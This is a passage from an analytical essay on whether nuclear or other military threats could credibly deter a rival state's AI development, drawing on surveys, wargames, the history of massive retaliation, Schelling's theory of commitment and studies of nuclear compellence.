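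To explain why the weapon matters when the number of dead is the same, Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find hacking less frightening than bombs. They also point out that a cyberattack is harder to trace, and that deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. The difficulty of tracing matters most for the dispute between effects and means. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin argue that the difference depends on whether an attack is covert. If they are right, some of the gap between 42% and 55% may reflect doubt about who was responsible. That doubt would matter less for AI, since it is mostly public knowledge who owns the largest data centers, but people would have other doubts, chiefly about whether the project was going to hurt anyone.

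The weapon used in the response also matters. In January 2023, *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asked 1,046 Americans to each compare ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a conflict with Japan. The strikes varied randomly in the weapon used, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"). The number killed had the largest influence, but when deaths and the chance of success were equal, respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional bombing, cluster munitions, chemical and biological weapons, and lastly nuclear weapons. When a nuclear strike had the higher chance of success and a non-nuclear strike the lower, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

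Of the targets in these experiments, a factory is about the closest to a data center. The ranking therefore suggests that Americans who wanted to stop a rival's AI project would rather hack it than bomb it, and that very few would start with a nuclear weapon. However, the respondents were considering a factory that supplied warships in a war that had already begun. They had much more reason to accept a strike than people who read that a rival is training a model in peacetime.

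Other surveys have found much more public support for nuclear strikes. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that a substantial percentage of respondents supported using nuclear weapons against Iranian civilians to shorten a hard ground war that the United States would have won anyway. Similarly, a majority in Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's 2017 study were willing to kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues think they found less support partly because they offered a wider choice of weapons and varied how well each would work. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and studies of nuclear-armed enemies tend to find less support for nuclear strikes. The public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is real, but people can set it aside when they think about their own soldiers dying. Support may be lower for a nuclear strike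 to stop AI development, because a training run kills no soldiers and the states whose projects a rival would most want to stop are nuclear-armed.

Kreps and Schneider say that a nuclear threat over a cyberattack would be believable only if it had widespread public support. This seems too strong, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's permission. Still, Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which public opposition made military officers warier of recommending force, and others in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. These surveys cover mainly Americans. Allison and colleagues expect similar attitudes in several other countries, such as Britain, France, India and Japan, because earlier surveys there gave similar results. Their list does not include China or Russia, the most likely sources of a threat against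 an American AI project.

### What players do in wargames

In a wargame, people argue with each other and settle on a plan, which is closer to how governments decide. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one with 580 players in 115 teams, run at sites including the Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

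The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they could hack the neighbor's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. Teams in the second learned that the neighbor could do this to them, teams in the third that both sides could do it, and teams in the fourth that neither could. The researchers deliberately made the descriptions extreme to test whether even a very powerful cyber weapon would change what people did.

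No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them could disable the neighbor's arsenal by hacking. Among teams with that ability and no weakness of their own, 21% used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of teams that had both the ability and the weakness. The 115 teams were split four ways, so 21% is only about six teams and the exact percentages are unreliable. The finding that the hacking option made teams more aggressive has broader support. Nearly 90% of the teams with the option put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, and most teams that had the option used it. Over 30% of the teams without it still included such an attack in their plans.

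Players often described hacking the command system as less escalatory than other options, although it meant disabling a nuclear arsenal in the middle of an invasion. This is bizarre if acts are judged only by their effects, because few things could alarm a nuclear-armed government more. The players seem to have judged the hack partly by how quiet and deniable it was. People ordering the sabotage of an AI project might also underestimate how escalatory it will seem to the other side.

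The teams most relevant to a state that fears a rival's AI are those whose neighbor could switch off their nuclear weapons and who had no similar ability themselves. None of these teams used nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, 60% of their players thought the weakness had made them more restrained, and in the second 48% did. This is some evidence against the idea that a government will attack as soon as its deterrent seems unreliable.

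This is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. A government watching a rival's training run would not have that reason for restraint, because its weapons would still work and its fear would be of losing them later. Some teams also dealt with the weakness in alarming ways. One team, which had both the weakness and the hacking option, authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbor. The team had come up with a nuclear threat against hacking, but used it to protect the nuclear arsenal itself, where such a threat is easiest to believe.

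The game Tantalus was built to measure whether a threat changes the mind of the side receiving it, which the surveys and the game described above did not measure. *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space* describes it as a contest among three countries that can spend limited resources on improving themselves or attacking each other. In each round, players choose an action and then see any threats from their opponents. If a threat applies to their chosen action, they may change it before it takes effect. This lets researchers observe the moment when deterrence works, which is almost impossible in real life.

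Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that the team released Tantalus to the public after a year of research on deterring cyberattacks. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) gives results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Players preparing a cyberattack were as likely to back down as players preparing a conventional attack. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. The effects view would also predict this, because nuclear retaliation does more damage. But players facing a possible cyberattack made threats far less often than players facing a conventional one, even though the threats would have worked about as well.

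These results conflict with the surveys less than they seem to. Kreps and Schneider's respondents were more reluctant to carry out a violent response to hacking, whereas hacking made no difference when Booth and Reddie watched people decide whether to risk such a response. The reluctance may therefore lie mainly with the side making the threat. But players in Tantalus lose only points, so a nuclear threat in the game is easier to believe than one from a president who would be risking real cities.

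### An act that has hurt nobody

Every cyberattack in the surveys had already done harm. A training run destroys nothing, and the worst harms predicted from it depend on what somebody might do with the model or what the model might do by itself. People who care about an act's effects therefore have no damage to respond to yet, and for people who care about the means, a computation resembles an airstrike even less than hacking a power grid does. Both groups have reasons to resist a violent response, though people who care about effects might still support one if they count the harm they expect.

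Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that governments will feel much urgency about expected harm. She classes AGI with the internet, radio and automation as a technology that works through information instead of physical force. States have mostly managed such technologies with loose norms or not at all, while they have negotiated treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. She thinks leaders feel less pressure to impose controls when harms are intangible and uses are ambiguous, especially if controls mean giving up an advantage. Autonomous weapons are an exception by her own account, since they are physical but have so far led only to a political declaration. Governments might also come to fear a technology quickly when it is developed abroad, even if they have been slow to regulate it at home.

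*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a survey experiment about the future of AI in the United States and China. Participants read that their national security team considered the situation a plausible existential threat and unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. 38% of them authorized it. The experiment didn't include an equally serious but more familiar threat, such as a missile deployment, so it doesn't show how much the involvement of AI put people off. It does show that a large minority will approve an attack based on a forecast, though most people won't, even when all their advisers recommend it.

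The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how much such reluctance matters. In Kreps and Schneider's figures, changing the attack from conventional to cyber cut support for airstrikes by about a quarter, from 55% to 42%. Survey support is not the chance that a government will act, but suppose the target lowers its estimate of that chance by the same proportion. An expected 10% chance of punishment would fall to about 7.6%, which is still enough to deter the earlier target with 40 to gain, whose threshold was 4%. The target with 400 to gain had a threshold of 40%, so a fall from 50% to 38% would lead it to go ahead.

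A discount of a quarter is probably too small for a training run, because respondents in Kreps and Schneider's survey were reacting to thousands of deaths. Nobody has measured the right figure. Doing so would require asking people about a completed computation, a predicted harm and a specific military response. The figure would also depend on exactly what the threatening state forbids. Lonergan observes that great powers have struggled to deter the development and use of malicious cyber capabilities in general, but have had more success in deterring specific attacks. By analogy, a threat against all advanced AI work would be less effective than one that named a particular act the rival could recognize and avoid.

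## Why did the threat of massive retaliation lose credibility?

In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration tried to deter many different acts with the threat of nuclear attack, a policy known as massive retaliation. It gave the Soviet Union and China reason to fear a nuclear attack if they or their allies invaded a neighbor, even if the invasion involved no nuclear weapons and was far from American soil. The United States had given up most of the policy by the early 1960s, and the debate over its flaws produced much of the modern theory of credibility.

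### A cheaper way to deter

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, American troops were still fighting in Korea and the government was heading for a deficit of over $9 billion. That October he approved NSC 162/2, a secret policy paper by the National Security Council (1953). The Council wanted to deter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost", because it feared that too much spending would damage the economy through inflation or heavy taxes. It therefore emphasized the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage". If fighting broke out, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions".

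The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what that last phrase meant, as Smith (1953) told Eisenhower in a *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*. A later version of the policy, which Wellerstein (2020) reproduces in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, called for using nuclear weapons in a general war, and in smaller operations if the president authorized it.

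Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented the policy of massive retaliation on January 12, 1954, in a speech called *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*. He compared it to policing, where households lock their doors but rely on a community force that can punish burglars instead of each hiring an armed guard. He argued that if the United States insisted on meeting every attack where it happened, it would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air. Security already cost over $50 billion a year. The administration had decided to depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing".

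Dulles had not promised to answer any communist attack with nuclear bombs, though many people understood him that way. His only mention of atomic energy concerned Eisenhower's plan for its peaceful use. He said local defense would always be important, denied having a "magic formula" against communist successes, and expected some setbacks. Still, he wanted potential aggressors to know they could not always choose the conditions of battle, and in 1954 they could hardly hear that without thinking of nuclear weapons. Ten weeks later, TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) described a confused national discussion about what he had meant. Eisenhower added to the confusion by saying the doctrine was not new.

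### Kaufmann's objection

The political scientist William Kaufmann set to work on a reply as soon as he had read the speech. Li (2018), in *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, a thesis on the Pentagon's civilian strategists, traces his argument. Kaufmann began with what an enemy has to believe before a threat can deter him:

1. The threatener is able to act.
2. The action would cost the enemy more than he stands to gain.
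3. The threatener really would act as it said.

The United States clearly had the bombers for a nuclear attack, and the damage to the Soviet Union would have outweighed the gain from taking any small country. It was harder to convince Soviet leaders that the United States would carry out its threat. The United States had just fought in Korea for three years and suffered about 137,000 casualties without using a nuclear weapon. Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude that it would not use one over a similar country next time.

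The Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, so it might attack American cities if the United States carried out the threat. Kaufmann later wrote that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than a nuclear exchange between the two countries. If the Soviets knew that Americans could make this comparison too, they had little reason to believe the threat.

Kaufmann proposed making a smaller threat, because a government that had shown it would fight a local war with conventional forces could credibly threaten to fight another. Dulles had called fighting local wars this way unaffordable, but Li reports that Kaufmann thought the country could afford to roughly triple its military budget.

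Korea, however, was ambiguous evidence that nuclear threats work. Dulles said the fighting had stopped because the enemy faced the possibility that the war would spread beyond the limits and methods it had chosen. But Stalin had died a few months before the armistice, and both sides had been stuck near the same line for two years, so it is hard to say how much the nuclear threat contributed.

The National Security Council had already conceded much of Kaufmann's case in secret. When the administration adopted the policy, the council thought growing Soviet nuclear power might weaken the American deterrent against "peripheral" aggression, and it expected the threat of general war to become less usable as such a war became more devastating for both sides.

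Hans Morgenthau, another political scientist, raised two more problems with the policy in *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), reprinted by Teaching American History. First, an aggressor might care enough about a local aim to risk nuclear war, as Morgenthau thought the Soviet Union might in Central Europe. Second, the administration was cutting three Army divisions and 100,000 naval personnel to save money, so in the next local war a president might have to choose between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb. Morgenthau feared that this would make the bomb more tempting. He also counted 15 references to cost in a speech of about 3,500 words, and suspected that the whole strategy might be "a matter of saving money".

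### Indochina, Hungary and the Taiwan Strait

Morgenthau had mentioned Indochina as a place where the United States might have no answer. France was fighting there against the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement that China supplied. Dulles had warned that open aggression by the Chinese army would have grave consequences, perhaps beyond Indochina. The warning may have prevented a Chinese invasion, but it didn't stop the supplies. In May 1954 the Viet Minh captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu. Eisenhower did not intervene, and France soon gave up the north of Vietnam.

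In 1956 Hungarians rose against their Soviet-backed government, and the Soviet army crushed them. The West did not intervene, and Schelling thinks the Soviet Union deterred it from doing so. Western leaders thought a Soviet military reaction was likely enough, and would be bad enough, that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though they did not think they were the weaker side. Washington wanted Moscow to reason the same way about places on the Western side of the line.

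Nuclear threats seemed to work better in the Taiwan Strait. In September 1954 China began shelling Quemoy, a small island just off its coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government in Taiwan still held. In January 1955 Chinese troops captured another island, Yijiangshan, and the Nationalists then evacuated the Dachen Islands with American help. Eisenhower said publicly in March that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets. China offered talks in April and the shelling died down. When it resumed in 1958, the United States again backed the Nationalists, and they kept Quemoy, which mattered more than the islands they had lost. Deterrence may not explain this, because China may never have meant to invade Quemoy. Schelling suspects that its leaders enjoyed being able to start a crisis there at will and keep it under control.

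Meanwhile, carrying out the threat was becoming more dangerous for the United States. In 1953 the National Security Council expected Soviet bombers to attack the United States on one-way missions, and in 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. That year Dulles wrote that America might rely less on "vast retaliatory power". He hoped that smaller nuclear weapons could stop an invasion of an ally where it happened, which would leave Moscow to decide whether to start an all-out war. In 1954 he had wanted to keep that decision for the United States.

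A declassified record at the National Security Archive, apparently from 1958, shows Dulles, the chief spokesman for massive retaliation, looking for an alternative. He recalled that the policy had assumed it was impossible to defend particular areas, and he asked whether new weapons now made it possible. At the same meeting he reported that Iran, a friendly country, was worried that the United States would not rush forces to its defense.

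### The case for the policy

The critics were partly attacking a policy that Eisenhower did not follow, since he never relied on nuclear threats alone. Historians who defend him point to his mix of diplomacy, alliances and selective use of conventional forces. In 1958 he landed more than ten thousand troops in Lebanon during a crisis there. Dulles had claimed he could deter aggression that would mean general war, and during Eisenhower's presidency the Soviet Union attacked no NATO country and nobody restarted the Korean War. Indochina and Hungary do not refute that claim, because China did not openly invade Indochina, and Hungary was already in the Soviet sphere.

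Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes two British historians on the purpose of massive retaliation. Michael Howard thought it made more sense as "a political expedient" or a diplomatic message than as a coherent strategy. Lawrence Freedman thought it "explained how the Korean War ought to have been fought". The article also quotes a description of massive retaliation as a doctrine of nonintervention. If that is right, Morgenthau's fear was mistaken in practice. Eisenhower had only a nuclear option in many places and usually chose to do nothing, which kept the United States out of several small wars.

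The defense is reasonable, but it does not prove that the Soviet Union would otherwise have attacked. In 1953 the National Security Council thought a deliberate general war unlikely not only because of American retaliation, but also because of the change of leadership in Moscow and unrest in Eastern Europe. The defense also undermines most of the original argument about cost, because if deterring local aggression took troops in Lebanon and a ring of alliances, the threat of massive retaliation was not enough by itself.

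President Kennedy replaced the policy in 1961 with flexible response, which meant having forces to match a challenge at several levels of violence. Kaufmann joined the Pentagon as a consultant that year. The first test came within months, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev again demanded an end to Western rights in West Berlin. Kennedy responded with a large buildup of conventional forces in Europe, according to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Massive retaliation questioned*. But he still threatened nuclear retaliation during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, promising "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union" if anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere.

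### When is a threat worth carrying out?

The formula for the target's decision included the chance of punishment, *p*, without explaining where it comes from. A target can estimate it by doing the threatener's sums. Let *T* be what the threatener loses by tolerating the act, and *K* what it loses by carrying out the threat, including anything the target does in return. Ignoring reputation for the moment, it acts only if

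*T* > *K*.

Suppose a state would lose 600 by tolerating a rival's project and 300 by punishing it. Its threat to punish is credible because punishing is the smaller loss. Now suppose the rival acquires nuclear weapons that can reach the state's cities, and *K*, the loss from punishing, rises to 3,000. The threat is no longer credible, because the state would still lose only 600 by tolerating the project. The threat of massive retaliation against local aggression lost credibility in roughly this way during the 1950s.

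The rival can also defeat the threat without any new weapons. With *K* still at 300, it splits the project into ten steps, and the threatener loses 60 from each. No single step is worth punishing, because the threatener would lose 300 to prevent a loss of 60. It lets each step pass and ends up losing 600, twice what it would have lost by resisting.

Schelling calls such small steps salami tactics and says a child must have invented them. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and is soon swimming out of sight. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, describes how the Soviet Union could take West Berlin in the same way, without the West ever seeing an obvious invasion. First there are clashes on the border, and a Red Army division arrives to keep things calm. Then the Soviets close the corridor to the city,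 and the East Germans offer to supply it.

A threatener that looked ahead would do better than the simple example implies. If punishing any step would stop that step and all later ones, the threatener could still avoid six steps' worth of harm by acting at the fifth. That harm totals 360, which is more than the 300 the threatener would lose by acting. At the sixth step, the avoidable harm is only 300, so acting gains nothing. The threatener should therefore act by the fifth step, and a rival that understood this would stop after four.

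This works only if the threatener knows how many steps there are and which one the rival has reached, and is confident that the rival will not stop by itself. Most importantly, the punishment has to end the project. If the rival repairs the damage and repeats the step, the threatener has lost 300 to postpone a loss of 60.

### Commitment

Schelling offers two solutions to this problem. The first is for a government to stake its reputation on responding. It then loses something extra, *R*, if it fails to respond, so it acts if *T* + *R* > *K*. For the government to respond to the 60-point step, *R* would have to be more than 240.

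In January 1955, Congress passed a resolution authorizing Eisenhower to defend Taiwan, then usually called Formosa. Schelling reads it as a ceremony for the Soviet bloc's benefit, in which the United States publicly added to its obligation so that it could not abandon Taiwan without an intolerable loss of prestige. Prestige mattered because if the United States failed to defend one place it had promised to defend, the Soviets would doubt its promises about others.

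A government can also remove its own ability to retreat. Chiang moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, where he could not easily evacuate them under fire. He then had to fight for the island, and the United States probably had to help him. Schelling thinks Washington might have been happier if the communists had taken Quemoy in 1949, so a commitment can bind a country to fight for something it does not want. And if a government made solemn promises about every small piece of territory, people would stop taking its promises seriously.

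Commitments work best where everyone can see the line. A commitment makes a violation harder to ignore, but it doesn't settle whether a small step counts as one. West Berlin had a clear boundary with Western troops inside it. The West's commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments interpreted their obligations narrowly and left it standing. Eisenhower and Dulles had said they might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether it seemed to be the start of an attack on Taiwan. This kept their options open but gave China room for salami tactics.

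### Leaving something to chance

The other solution is to threaten a risk of nuclear war. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes this in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". Nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over one small encroachment, but a government can believably threaten to do something that might lead to war. In Berlin, Schelling says, the West threatened "to initiate a process that may quickly get out of hand".

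Suppose that losing control would do 3,000 units of harm to each side. The rival takes a step that does the threatener 60 units of harm, and the threatener responds by sending troops to the border. This carries a 1.5% chance of losing control, so the expected harm to each side is 45. The threatener is willing to run this risk if doing so makes the rival reverse the step. If the step is worth only 40 to the rival, the rival should back down. A risk below about 1.3% would be too small to make the rival back down, and one above 2% would be too large for the threatener to accept.

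If the step were worth 80 to the rival, no level of risk would work, because the rival would accept a risk of up to about 2.7% and the threatener would give up at 2%. When both would suffer equally in a disaster, this kind of threat favors the side that cares more about the issue. Repeating the threat is also dangerous, because ten separate risks of 1.5% add up to about a 14% chance of disaster.

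Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. Two are forms of commitment, binding oneself irrevocably and staking something that would be forfeited by backing down. The others are making the victim unsure what it would be rational to do and appearing to be irrational. Schelling doubts that a government which has to look responsible can cultivate a reputation for madness. But he thinks a reputation for occasionally reacting unnecessarily may help, because a rival testing the limits then can't be sure that any small step is safe.

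### From Quemoy to data centers

A government that threatened nuclear attack over a rival's AI project would begin with roughly the credibility problem that Eisenhower's policy ended up with. The United States and China lead in AI and both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, so *K* is already very high. The budget motive may also return. A government that can't afford to compete in AI could find a threat attractive because it already owns the missiles, but saving money wouldn't give the rival any reason to believe the threat.

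AI progress is also very easy to divide into small steps. A developer can double its computing power in ten increases of about 7% each. The record for computing power at a single site has recently doubled every seven months, and at that pace there would be one such increase every three weeks. Developers also make gains through better algorithms, which outsiders may not see at all. Each step that passes without a response makes it harder to claim that the next one is intolerable. Anticipating later steps would help only if a strike could end the project, and bombing a data center usually just delays it.

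The main difference with AI is that the stakes are higher. Nobody thought the United States would cease to exist if it lost Quemoy, but a government might think a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenseless. That fear makes salami tactics harder for the rival. If the government puts *T* at 10,000 instead of 600, and the harm it would suffer from punishing the rival (*K*) is 300, the rival needs at least 34 equal steps to keep each one below the threshold. A nuclear arsenal makes the tactics easier again, because if the prospect of retaliation raises *K* to 3,000, four steps are enough.

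*T* is also an expected loss, so a government that sees a 5% chance that the project will lead to a loss of 10,000 should value stopping it at only 500. A nuclear exchange would threaten its survival too, and much sooner. A state that fears for its survival can therefore more believably threaten to run some risk of nuclear war over AI, for example by sabotaging a data center, than to start one deliberately. Even then, if its rival sees the stakes the same way, the state can't count on being the side that cares more.

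The steps may also be unequal. If nine of them each do the threatener 10 units of harm and the last does 510, the project does the same total harm as before, but the last step is worth punishing even if the punishment does the threatener 300 units of harm. Handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, the step Hendrycks and Khoja worry about most, might be such a step. The threatener could then ignore the small steps, provided it recognized the large one before the rival had finished taking it.

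## How often have nuclear threats changed what other states do?

Kaufmann argued against massive retaliation by reasoning about what Soviet leaders would believe. More recently, political scientists have tried to test such reasoning by checking whether states with nuclear weapons got their way more often in past disputes. Their results conflict, largely because they counted different things.

### Counting threats and counting crises

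Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted threats and concluded, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". Sechser had assembled the data for *Militarized Compellent Threats* (2011) because earlier research had concentrated on deterrence. The data cover 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats involved several states, so there are 242 pairs of threatener and target. Sechser and Fuhrmann set out the evidence more fully in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their later book.

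Sechser and Fuhrmann count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force. By that standard, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time and states without them 32%. After adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, the rates were 29% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The data therefore show no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, even against targets that had none, but they don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective either.

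Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this partly to the limits of nuclear weapons, which can destroy a city but can't seize a canal or free hostages. Using one would also bring an enormous backlash, and the state making a demand rarely has its own survival at stake. The United States could not make North Korea return the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or make Iran release the American embassy hostages in 1979, although neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

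In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Beardsley and Asal counted international crises rather than threats, using the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which includes crises in which nobody made a threat. They found that between 1945 and 2000, nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against states without nuclear weapons, and that those crises tended to be shorter. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

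Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He thinks that side expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a higher risk of one. In the earlier brinkmanship example, the threatener gave up at a 2% risk of war and the more determined rival at about 2.7%. If a larger arsenal cut the threatener's loss in a war from 3,000 to 2,000, the threatener would accept a risk of up to 3% and could outlast the rival.

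### Why the results disagree

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that roughly 85% of the crises in the dataset used by Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had demanded anything of the other.

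The studies also define success differently. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War, so many researchers count the crisis as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait and the coalition had to fight. Their definition suits the question of whether a threat can replace an attack.

Kroenig (2013) replied on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva that something must be wrong with Sechser's data. In 10 of 29 statistical models in Sechser and Fuhrmann's appendix, a state's threat was significantly less likely to succeed if it had nuclear weapons, and in some models the same was true if it had stronger conventional forces. Kroenig found it absurd that weakness would help a state coerce others. The result is odd, but it could be real if weak states make threats only when they are confident of success. Kroenig answered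 that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own tests rule this out, though the two scholars concede that only an experiment could settle the matter.

Kroenig's data list each of 26 contests twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 entries. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that a labeling error had spoiled his correction for this. After they fixed the error and adjusted for the small sample, the chance of seeing a pattern as strong as Kroenig's if arsenal size made no difference was about 7%, instead of the 0.3% implied by his original figures. Researchers usually want less than 5%. A secure second-strike capability was more consistently linked to winning than a larger arsenal was, but Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

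Bell and Macdonald's *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) gives a more general reason for the disagreement. Nuclear crises work in different ways, so an average over all of them depends heavily on which ones the researcher includes. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley objects that their results may depend on which state they label the challenger. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the challenger could be the Soviet Union, which put the missiles in Cuba, or the United States, which demanded their removal.

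### Threats that leave no trace

All these studies could miss the most effective threats, because a state that gives way early enough never appears in the data. Suppose a nuclear-armed country has 100 disputes. In 60, the opponent fears the weapons so much that it gives way before being threatened. The other 40 opponents care a great deal about the issue, and threats succeed against only 8 of them. A country without nuclear weapons also has 100 disputes. Only 10 of its opponents give way before being threatened, and threats succeed against 29 of the other 90. The data would show threats succeeding 20% of the time for the nuclear-armed country and 32% of the time for the other, even though opponents gave way to the nuclear-armed country in 68 disputes and to the other in only 39.

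The nuclear-armed country got its way in 68 disputes and the other country in 39. But a researcher who counted threats would find that they succeeded 20% of the time for the nuclear-armed country and 32% for the other, the same rates Sechser and Fuhrmann found, and might conclude that nuclear weapons don't help.

Success rates also don't measure how much a state demands. A country that trusts its nuclear arsenal might demand a province where a weaker country would demand fishing rights. The two could succeed equally often, even though the first gained far more because of its arsenal.

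Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs of this kind of selection. If easy opponents gave way before being threatened, the threats nuclear-armed states did make should have involved unusually hard cases. But 51% of these states' demands concerned territory or who would govern the target, compared with 72% for other states. A statistical model that estimated both when states make threats and whether the threats succeed gave the same overall result. Beardsley points to a kind of selection that these tests don't cover. Ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so they may have faced harder disputes regardless of their weapons.

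Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, doubt that there are many silent successes, in which a state gives something up before it is threatened. They argue that a state would do so only over a very important issue, which outsiders would notice, and they know of no example. They also argue that a state would usually do better to wait, since the threat might never come. This reasoning is good for things a state already has but weaker for things it never started, because a government that dropped a plan out of fear might leave nothing for outsiders to notice.

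### Ten nuclear demands

Downes and Glaser mainly object that hardly any of the cases in these studies involve a nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data contain 50 pairs in which the threatener had nuclear weapons, and in 44 of them Downes and Glaser found no sign that it had used those weapons to send a message. They searched instead for every occasion since 1945 when a state backed a demand with a nuclear threat, either in words or by an action such as putting bombers on alert, and found ten.

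| Year | Threatener and target | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | Failure; they left, very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
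| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failure |
| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Success |
| 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure; the signal was too unclear |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Failure; Egypt complied, very likely for other reasons |
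| 2001–02 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over suspects | Failure; very little compliance |

Three successes in ten is 30%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be below 10% or above 60%. The coding is also open to dispute. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threats over Suez as successes because Britain and France withdrew. Downes and Glaser call the threats a bluff, and Eisenhower was also pressing both countries to stop.

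Counting the successes also overstates what the threats achieved. In 1945 the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima when it made its threat, and it destroyed Nagasaki before Japan surrendered. In 1962 Kennedy gave something in return, promising not to invade Cuba and secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked China only to resume negotiations. No nuclear-armed state on the list gave up a major national project because of a nuclear threat without getting something in return.

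*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the published version of Downes and Glaser's paper, divides the threats into two types. In the first, the target knew that a nuclear threat was possible and could have backed out earlier. States that stay in such a crisis tend to be well matched in strength and determination, so the size of their arsenals doesn't predict which will win. In the second, the threat surprises a target that has not yet taken nuclear weapons into account. The target is more likely to give way if the threatener could do far more nuclear damage than the target could do in return.

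### Iraq in 1991

All the threats in the table were compellent. The closest case of using nuclear weapons to deter a different kind of act came during the Gulf War, when the United States wanted to stop Iraq from using chemical or biological weapons. Sagan examines the case in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000).

On January 9, 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Saddam and Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if he ordered unconscionable acts. Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, and deliberately left the impression that the United States might answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Bush had decided in December that it would not, but he and his advisers kept this secret because they saw no reason to reassure Iraq. Baker later called the policy "calculated ambiguity".

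Iraq used neither chemical nor biological weapons in the war. Its former head of military intelligence, Wafic al-Samarrai, said afterwards that Saddam had been certain that the response would be nuclear. Aziz and other officials gave United Nations inspectors a similar explanation in 1995. Many American officials concluded that the threat had worked.

Sagan gives three reasons for doubt. By 1995 Iraq had an interest in presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats. Saddam may have been worried about himself, because Baker had also threatened to remove his government, but wanted to tell his commanders that he was saving Iraqis from a nuclear attack. Finally, Bush's letter forbade Iraq to use chemical or biological weapons, support terrorism or destroy Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraq did the last two anyway.

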